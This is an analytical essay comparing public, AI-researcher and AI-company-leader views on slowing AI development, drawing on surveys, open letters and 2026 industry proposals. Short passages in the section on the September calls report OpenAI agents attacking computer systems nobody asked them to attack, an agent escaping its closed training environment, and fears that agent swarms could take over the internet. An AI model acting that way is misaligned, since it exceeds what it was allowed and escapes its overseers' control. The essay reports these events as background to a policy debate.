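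The UCL team listed 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. This population is wider than the one Grace and colleagues surveyed, because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI. They worked in 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%), although the survey was only in English.

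The team asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 29% agreed and four in ten disagreed, so about three in ten did neither. In the AI Impacts survey, 38.4% preferred faster progress, including 15.6% who preferred much faster progress. The 29% falls between these figures, so the two surveys give roughly similar estimates of the share of researchers who favour speed.

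The four in ten researchers who disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible cannot all be counted as supporters of slowing it. A researcher who is content with the current pace could disagree with that statement, as could one who wants a complete halt. Subtracting the share who disagreed from the 64% of Americans who say AI is moving too fast would therefore not measure the gap between expert and public support for slowing.

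In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This group was also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable).

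The group more worried about catastrophe is also more in favor of moving fast. One possible explanation is that people who think AGI is coming anyway see little point in delay. In the decision rule, this means they take Δp, the reduction in risk from slowing, to be close to zero. That reasoning is incomplete, because even an inevitable technology may be safer if it arrives after people have learned to control it. Another possible explanation is that some researchers who expect AGI want it soon while others fear it, and the enthusiasts are more numerous. The 5% who named existential risk or control are far too few to determine the group's average view on speed.

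Researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype (7%, compared with 4% in universities) or jobs (9%, compared with 7%) as their main worry. Almost none named environmental harm, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organisations. But similar shares in both sectors agreed that most people don't understand the potential risks of AI, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Working for a company might make researchers dismissive of public fears, but people who already think those fears are exaggerated may also be more willing to work for one.

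### What worries researchers most

The UCL team also asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4% concerned existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common. Very few answers concerned the pace of AI, with 1.6% about the speed of development and 1.0% about the possibility that progress might stall or pause.

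The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team defined its categories. Alignment and control, meaning ensuring that AI follows human values and stays under human control, was a separate category with 4.0%. Advanced AI had 2.0%, unspecified safety fears had 1.6% and human disempowerment had 1.0%. Because one answer could fall into several categories, these and existential risk together account for at most 12% of researchers, so at least 88% were most worried about something else.

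This doesn't contradict the median estimate of 5% in the AI Impacts survey. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe decades from now and still worry most about misinformation, which is already a problem. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, goes too far in answering that the survey "suggests not". The question allowed only one main worry, so it can't show how many researchers would have ranked existential risk second or third.

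### Researchers and the British public

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL took several questions from surveys of the British public, including one by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) in 2023, so they could compare researchers' views on the risks and benefits of AI with the public's.

| View of AI | AI researchers, summer 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
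| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

Researchers and the public agreed much more about the possible harms. Disinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime were the top three for both groups. Fourth was worse customer service for the public and less social interaction for researchers. On one issue, training data, researchers were stricter than the public. Among academic researchers, 47% would have required companies to get the creator's explicit permission to train AI on text and images, compared with 43% of researchers in industry and 37% of the public, though a quarter of the public didn't know.

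The researchers' optimism about benefits gives them a larger B in the decision rule, which could make them less willing to slow AI even if they feared the same harms as much as the public does. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because two groups can tick the same harms on a list without thinking them equally likely or equally bad, and neither the table nor the list measures the preferred pace.

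The comparison is also between researchers from around the world and the public of one country, who were surveyed a year earlier. O'Donovan and colleagues checked the British researchers separately and found no substantial differences on the major issues. The time difference matters more, because the public has since become warier. In the ONS survey of June 2026, 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits, up from 28% in 2023, while the share who thought the benefits at least matched the risks was almost unchanged at 56%. If researchers' views have not changed since 2024, the gap between the shares of the public and of researchers who see more risk than benefit has grown from 19 points to 29.

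### The dispute over how to survey researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts asked researchers the wrong kind of question. AI researchers know how to build and test systems, but nobody has special knowledge of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Asking for a number treats a guess as expert knowledge and, they say, hides the uncertainty and diversity of opinion that are normal in science. They think asking scientists to reflect on their own field would be more useful. Such estimates can also spread beyond the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines in January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

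Such numbers may be unstable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI changed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. People gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. She accepts that the forecasts are rough and sometimes inconsistent, but thinks they are worth having for two reasons. First, the survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. Second, governments have to guess about the future whenever they decide to speed up or restrain a technology, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. On the lightning experiment, she points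 out that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%.

Grace is right that the 5%, even as a rough figure, is enough to counter the claim that no researcher is worried. The UCL critics are right that it supports little beyond that. A government that used it in a cost-benefit calculation would be relying on a number that doubled when the question named a cause. The criticism applies less to the AI Impacts question about pace, because researchers need no special foresight to report which speed they prefer, although their preferences may rest partly on poor forecasts.

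Grace also defends her sampling, and her argument is stronger here. Her team kept the invitation vague and paid respondents, while UCL offered no payment. Grace puts UCL's response rate at 4% and her own at 15%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for UCL. The two UCL figures differ because 7,595 people started the survey but the team analysed only 4,260 responses. Grace's 15% for the AI Impacts survey counts everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison, though it is still only about half the AI Impacts rate.

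Critics of the AI Impacts survey suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. Grace thinks this is probably true of safety researchers, but that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In the most extreme case, where all of them preferred slower progress, excluding them would lower support for slower progress from 34.7% to about 27% and raise support for faster progress from 38.4% to about 43%.

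The bias could also run in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who think developing AI is a mistake are less likely to spend years working on it and publish at leading AI conferences. Adjusting for non-response would not correct this, because people who never published there were never invited to take the survey.

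### Surveys since 2024

Several newer expert surveys cover related subjects but not the preferred pace of development. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has published the views of 475 of its members. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. Like the American polls that offered a choice between careful and fast development, this question doesn't show whether respondents want a slowdown, because a researcher who thinks today's pace already carries acceptable risks could choose the first option. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and people who expect that may see less need to slow development.

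The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, runs monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes their aim as tracking beliefs about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, which are forecasts rather than preferences. The institute's policy questions are also forecasting questions. In its June 2026 report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated when a government would restrict the release of an AI model. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. These estimates don't show whether the experts favored such a restriction.

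In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. At least on this measure, the public expects slower progress than experts do, so its greater support for slowing AI probably doesn't come from overestimating how quickly AI's abilities will grow.

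Leaders in AI safety are much more worried about extinction than AI researchers in general, but a survey at their 2026 Summit on Existential Security did not establish what pace they prefer either. It covered existential risk, the arrival of AGI and how to divide resources. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Self-selection can raise the figure further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median in the 40–60% range before the event began, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Neither group represents AI researchers as a whole, whose median estimate in 2023 was 5%.

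Rapid AI progress since 2023 does not by itself show that researchers now want a slowdown, because their concern does not always rise when they expect advanced AI sooner. Between their 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues found that the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the average probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%.

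Repeating the 2023 question would best test whether researchers' views have moved towards the public's. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 with nearly identical questions, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. That wave also let people who declined to take part explain why. Only 12 did, but one of the reasons they gave was a worry that the survey would help people who campaign for slower AI. If many researchers declined for that reason, the survey would overstate support for slowing.

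## What company leaders and staff say about slowing down

Almost nobody surveys the people who run AI companies, so their views on the pace of development appear only in essays, open letters, interviews and social media posts. These statements are good evidence of what someone has committed to in public, because journalists, rivals and courts can hold them to it later, but poor evidence of how common a view is. When 1,171 employees of AI companies signed a statement in July 2026, nobody counted the colleagues who read it and declined, so the number can't be converted into a percentage and compared with AP-NORC's 64%.

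Company leaders also have money at stake, but it isn't obvious whether that makes them more or less likely to support a slowdown. A slowdown could lose them customers or preserve their lead over smaller rivals. Statements that require some sacrifice from the speaker are therefore more informative than statements that only ask others to act.

### Three open letters

Four company leaders come up often in this debate. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk founded xAI, now called SpaceXAI.

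| Letter | What the signers asked for | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, imposed by governments if necessary | Musk | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Musk |
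| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support | None of the four | All four |

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed only the statement that required nothing of their own companies. Musk signed the pause letter but incorporated xAI in the same month, so his signature is a poor guide to his own plans.

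In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that the slowdown proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about how to control dangerous ones. He now argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, which means that his estimate of Δp in the decision rule has risen from close to zero to large.

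### The staff statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to help build tools to control the pace of automated AI development, meaning AI that does AI research. The signers argue that the world may need more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and stresses that it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

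Some news reports missed that distinction. A CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented the signers as urging the government to slow AI development. Some of them do want that, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, was more cautious and said he signed to make the "possible need" for coordination widely known. Because both signed the same text, the signatures don't show how many staff share Gao's view. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also risked little by signing something their employers endorsed.

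### The September calls

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, a few days after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about AI. Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

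Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees so they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, but made the other two depend on rivals and governments. Outside evaluators don't slow a company down by themselves, but they make a promise to slow down easier to believe. He also ruled out a pause, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

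Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed that the pace should be slower. Altman also promised outside evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which committed him to nothing. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so he was not a disinterested rival.

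OpenAI's actions are better evidence than these endorsements. In August it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost". Both decisions responded to particular dangers and did not commit the company to slowing down in general.

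### The antitrust dispute

The Sherman Act, an 1890 US law, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly could fall under it, since customers would get less for their money than they would under competition. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold the safety talks a coordinated slowdown would need. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework for safety standards but said OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The two positions are compatible because a company can test its own models more carefully without permission, while an agreement with its rivals about speed is legally much riskier.

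On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's remarks about a waiver. These statements look like weak evidence, because executives can publicly endorse the same idea without having agreed to anything. A statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, may help the plaintiffs more. Two days before the suit, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported him saying that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, though talking about safety is different from agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

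Critics doubt that the companies need a waiver, or that safety is why they want one. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes the exemption as broad, although Amodei requested a narrow one. Antitrust lawyers have objected more to the method than to the aim. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most expert contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

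If these lawyers are right, the lack of a waiver is a poor excuse for not sharing tests or agreeing on safety standards, but a better one for not agreeing to limit the pace of AI development. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July might not help companies agree on such a limit, because its exemption, as Mills (2026) describes it in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, would cover companies that share information about threats.

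### The limits proposed in November

On 30 November, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced measures that slow Anthropic. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. For a company that finishes such a model every three months, two weeks is about 15% of the cycle, though the real delay would be smaller if other work continued in the meantime. Both delays are modest, but Anthropic accepted them without waiting for its competitors.

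Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it, so the proposal doesn't yet slow OpenAI.

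They also proposed measuring progress by perplexity, as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the week before. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives the words that actually come next an average probability of one in ten (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 10. A limit would specify how low the score could go before a company had to prove that its safeguards were adequate.

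The measure can miss dangerous improvements. A company near the limit could use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, to make its model better at hacking, for example, without making it much better at predicting text. The limit would then mainly provide false reassurance. The heads of the two companies both want limits, but Amodei's would restrict how quickly models improve rather than how capable they become.

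### The case against slowing

President Trump's main objection is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Amodei also takes the rivalry seriously. Anthropic wants the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, and he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can detect a secret training run, and he accepts that compliance would be hard to verify. Trump's objection applies much more strongly to a long American slowdown with no Chinese equivalent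 than to a six-week delay at one company.

Trump also doubts the danger, and said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has played down the risk as well, though his company would sell fewer chips if companies trained fewer models. Some researchers argued this in more detail in 2023. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the pause letter because he thought existing systems were far from human-level intelligence, and he preferred to regulate products rather than research. His premise is weaker now, because by November 2026 an AI had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A system can be brilliant at mathematics and still be safe, but opponents of slowing can no longer rely on AI being too weak to matter.

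Others object that a slowdown would delay AI's benefits. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, opposed the 2023 pause partly because new applications could help in education and health care. Later that year, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths. Amodei has a personal reason to take this argument seriously, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, which makes B in the decision rule very large for him, but he still wants to slow down. So he and Andreessen probably disagree about how much risk a delay would remove.

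Another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, questioned Amodei's motives. He wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and for concentrating power in Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, since a small company might find strict testing rules harder to afford than Anthropic would. But it can't explain why Anthropic would delay its own next model.

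David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, opposes an industry-wide slowdown but not slowdowns by individual companies. He said that companies should make their products safe, slowing down if necessary, without bargaining for an antitrust exemption in return. He was also open to transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent, according to a Chinese summary of his Bloomberg interview, 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). His position is consistent, but it doesn't solve the companies' main problem, which is that each might be willing to slow down if the others did, yet fear losing customers if it went first.

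### The position in December 2026

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Musk, have said they want a slower pace. It was fair to say that the public wanted slowing and the industry did not when the heads of those three companies declined to sign the pause letter, but it is no longer accurate. The firmest opposition to slowing comes from the Trump administration, Nvidia and some investors. The public didn't take its view from the companies, since Pew found in February 2026, seven months before Amodei's essay, that 63% of American adults said AI was moving too quickly. Whether people now believe the companies matters for the distrust explanation.

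The public and these leaders still differ over how much slowing they want and on what terms. Amodei promises that progress "will still seem fast", and OpenAI intends to keep building smarter systems. Someone who told a pollster that AI was developing too fast might consider a six-week delay and a two-week wait far too short. The leaders' larger proposals also depend on their rivals joining in. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey likewise answered on the assumption that every project would change speed together, but the public pace questions had no such condition. As of December 2026, most of the public thinks AI is moving too fast, and the heads of several leading companies agree but will slow down substantially only if their competitors do.

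## Putting the same questions to the public and to experts

AP-NORC's 64% and AI Impacts' 34.7% come from different questions asked almost three years apart, and either difference could widen the apparent gap or hide part of it. A matched question, put to the public and experts in the same words at about the same time, removes both problems. If the wording makes people favor caution, it affects both groups, and subtracting one share from the other cancels most of the effect.

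Asking the public and experts the same questions may not remove all the effects of wording. Researchers who settled their views on AI years ago are probably harder to sway with a phrase than people who are considering the subject for the first time. The same words can also bring different things to mind. When asked about "AI", one person thinks of a chatbot and another of software that predicts the shapes of proteins. Matching the questions also doesn't correct for differences in who chooses to answer them.

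Four studies put matched questions about AI to the public and to experts between 2023 and 2025, and one of them asked both groups directly how fast AI should develop. (The UCL comparison of researchers with the British public reused the public's questions, but a year later.)

### A matched question about pace

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed both the public and experts in October 2023, the same month as the AI Impacts survey. They recruited 396 registered American voters from an opt-in panel, and 118 experts by emailing about 8,000 people who had published papers at AI conferences. Respondents chose among four policies: accelerating AI development, maintaining its pace, slowing it, or pausing it indefinitely.

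Voters wanted slower development than the experts did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested the difference with the chi-squared statistic, which compares how many people in each group gave each answer with how many would be expected to if both groups held the same opinions. The result was 56.04. With two groups and four possible answers, chance alone would produce a value above 16.3 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 surveys, so sampling chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

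A large chi-squared value does not mean a large gap, because the statistic grows with the number of respondents. It does, however, set a rough upper limit. Suppose "slow" and "pause indefinitely" count as one answer, and the other two options as another. Combining answers can never raise chi-squared, and with only two answers left it equals

N × w(1 − w) × d² ÷ [p(1 − p)]

where N is the number of respondents, w is the experts' share of them, p is the share of all respondents who want slowing, and d is the gap. Here N is 514 and w is 0.23. The largest possible d occurs when p is one half, and comes to about 0.39.

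The gap in October 2023 was therefore at most about 39 points among the people who responded. This limit is approximate because the voters' answers were weighted. The 29-point gap from the mismatched surveys is within the limit, but so is a much smaller gap. For example, some voters may have chosen a pause where experts chose to slow down. That would raise chi-squared without changing the gap, since both answers count as slowing.

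The expert sample is the weak part of this study. Only about 1.5% of those emailed completed the survey, a tenth of the response rate AI Impacts reports. Because of non-response bias, the true gap could be much wider or narrower than the measured one. Even a random sample of 118 people would have a margin of error of ±9 points. The direction of the result is more reliable than any estimate of its size, especially since the mismatched surveys point the same way.

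Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked both groups to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, ranging from misinformation and biased systems to the collapse of civilisation. Voters gave higher ratings than experts on both scales, but the two groups ranked the kinds of risk similarly. They seem to disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about which dangers matter most.

Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by damage, so modest differences in both ratings can produce a larger difference in expected harm. If someone rates both 20% higher than an expert does, the expected harm implied by their ratings is 44% higher (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). The ratings don't measure how much of that harm slower AI development would prevent.

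More than half of each group wanted international bodies, rather than national governments or companies, to manage the risks, so the experts' reluctance to slow down doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of outside control. International management could, in principle, address the Trump administration's objection that a country that slows down alone will fall behind, but a preference for it is still far from an agreement that China would sign.

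### Pew's paired survey of 2024

The largest matched comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from its randomly recruited panel between 12 and 18 August 2024, and 1,013 experts between 14 August and 31 October. The experts all lived in the United States and were authors and presenters at 21 conferences. These conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so the experts were a broader group than the one AI Impacts surveyed.

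Pew asked the public and experts what they expect from AI, what worries them and how they view regulation, but not how fast they want AI to develop. Their answers are indirectly relevant to that question because they show which of the beliefs behind a preference about pace the two groups share.

Experts and the public differ most about AI's benefits. Among experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 76% of experts and 24% of the public said AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally.

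Few adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but most didn't expect a negative one either. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* reports that 35% of adults expected a negative effect, 33% expected an equal mix of positive and negative effects, and 16% were unsure. Among experts, 15% expected a negative effect. The gap between the two groups was 39 points for a positive effect and 20 points for a negative one. In terms of the decision rule, the bigger disagreement seems to be about B, the benefits lost to a delay, although the question didn't mention delay.

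Uncertainty among the public explains little of this difference. A third of adults were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, compared with 9% of experts. Among people who gave an opinion, about 36% of the public and 84% of experts expected to benefit, so excluding unsure respondents only reduces the difference from 52 points to 48.

Gender explains somewhat more of the difference. Male experts were much more likely than female experts to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country (63% to 36%). The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' figure would fall to about 50%, and the difference from the public would shrink from 39 points to about 33, which is still wide. Women in the expert sample were also three times as likely as women in the general public to expect a positive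 effect.

Pew Research Center also asked about AI's effect on particular parts of life. The public was most hopeful about medical care, where 44% expected a positive effect, compared with 84% of experts. On the economy, the figures were 21% and 69%. Few people in either group thought AI would be good for elections (9% of the public and 11% of experts), and experts were more likely than the public to think it would be bad for them, by 61% to 50%. The experts' optimism about medical care and the economy therefore does not reflect a general tendency to favor AI.

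### Jobs, and the case of truck drivers

Most of the public (64%) thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Among the experts, 19% expected more jobs and a third expected little difference.

The pattern changes when the question names an occupation. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers and about 60% expected fewer for journalists. The public was more pessimistic than experts about teachers (43% to 31%), but experts were more pessimistic about lawyers (38% to 23%) and truck drivers (62% to 33%). About a fifth of the public was unsure about truck drivers, but even if all of them had expected job losses, the public's figure would have reached only 54%.

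Experts' higher opinion of self-driving vehicles probably explains the truck-driver result. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, found that 51% of experts thought AI would be better than people at driving passengers around, compared with 19% of the public. AI experts were also more likely than the public to share the forecast of Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who worries about self-driving trucks.

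This result makes it harder to attribute the public's caution simply to overestimating what AI can do. People expected less of self-driving technology than experts did, and therefore expected less disruption from it. Someone who moved closer to the experts' view of self-driving trucks might well become keener to slow AI down. Moving closer to the experts' view of jobs as a whole would have the opposite effect, so learning what experts think would not push everyone the same way.

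Experts expected losses in many occupations but were divided about jobs overall, perhaps because they expected new kinds of work to replace the old, as has happened with earlier technologies. The public might accept that and still want a slower pace, since a new job in another city ten years later is little help to a driver who is out of work now.

### Worries the two groups share

Experts worried about some things as much as the public did. McClain and colleagues report that 70% of experts and 66% of adults were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were that concerned about bias. The public was more concerned than experts about job losses (56% compared with 25%) and the loss of human connection (57% compared with 37%).

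Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* found a similar overlap. It compared answers to similar questions from a representative sample of American adults and a worldwide selection of experts. Both groups named privacy as the area where AI was most likely to have negative effects by 2040. Because the experts were not a scientific sample and the questions were not identical, this adds only a little to Pew's evidence.

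Pew Research Center found that 35% of adults and 20% of experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans over the next 20 years. The gap was wider in the share who thought such harm unlikely, which was 46% among experts but only 18% among adults. "Major harm" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction, so people who gave the same answer could have had very different events in mind.

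### Regulation and confidence in companies

The public and experts differ widely on AI's benefits but have similar views on regulation. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts were more concerned that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. More experts (21%) than adults (16%) were unsure. Most people in both groups also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives (55% of the public and 57% of experts).

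Pew's regulation question doesn't measure how much regulation people want. An expert who wants companies to publish their test results and a voter who wants a government licence for every new model can both say regulation is too weak. Respondents were also judging the prospects for regulation in the summer and autumn of 2024, before the change of administration, so their answers could easily be different now.

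People who worry about weak regulation don't necessarily want slower AI development. If Pew's experts supported slower progress at the same rate as the AI Impacts researchers did a year earlier, at least 21% of Pew's experts worried about too little regulation without wanting AI to slow down. The two samples differ, so the figure is only a guide, but it helps explain how experts can be close to the public on regulation and far from it on pace.

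According to McClain and colleagues, 62% of adults and 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Similar shares, 59% of adults and 55% of experts, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

The 55% figure for experts varied by employer. At colleges and universities, 60% of experts had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% at private companies. University experts were therefore as sceptical as the public, and the 21-point gap between the two groups of experts was about five times the gap between experts as a whole and the public. A survey with more company staff would have found experts more trusting than the public.

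Company staff may know about safety work that outsiders can't see, or they may find it uncomfortable to think badly of an employer. People who distrust AI companies are also less likely to join one. The figures can't separate these possibilities. But the two groups of experts had similar confidence in the government, which suggests that company staff were not simply more trusting in general.

Pew's expert results describe only those who answered, because nobody knows the true make-up of the population of AI experts and Pew therefore could not weight the sample to resemble it. The public sample's weakness is its low cumulative response rate. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* reports that this rate was only 3%, although 91% of the panel members invited took part.

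### AI with subjective experience

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked the public and experts matched questions about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel things from a first-person point of view. Such systems may not exist, but they asked directly whether governments should hold a technology back, which Pew did not.

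The survey ran in May 2024, with 825 American adults from an online panel and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The researchers came from the list AI Impacts had compiled for its 2023 survey, and 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. The participating researchers lived around the world, 45% of them in North America. The invitation said only that the survey was about AI, which should have limited self-selection by people with strong views on machine consciousness.

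The public leaned towards having the government discourage such systems, with 41% in favour and 27% against. Researchers leaned the other way, with 24% in favour and 55% against. Each respondent saw a random half of the policy statements, so about 380 adults and 260 researchers answered this one. The 17-point difference in support has a margin of error of about ±7 points. Fewer people in both groups supported an outright ban (31% of the public and 15% of researchers), and in each group more people opposed it than supported it.

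The two groups gave similar forecasts of when these systems would arrive. Among respondents who gave a year by which they saw a 50% chance of this happening, the median was 2050 in both groups, and a test that combined all the forecasts found no significant difference. Expectations about timing therefore can't explain much of the disagreement over policy, but expectations of danger might, because 59% of the public and 46% of researchers thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

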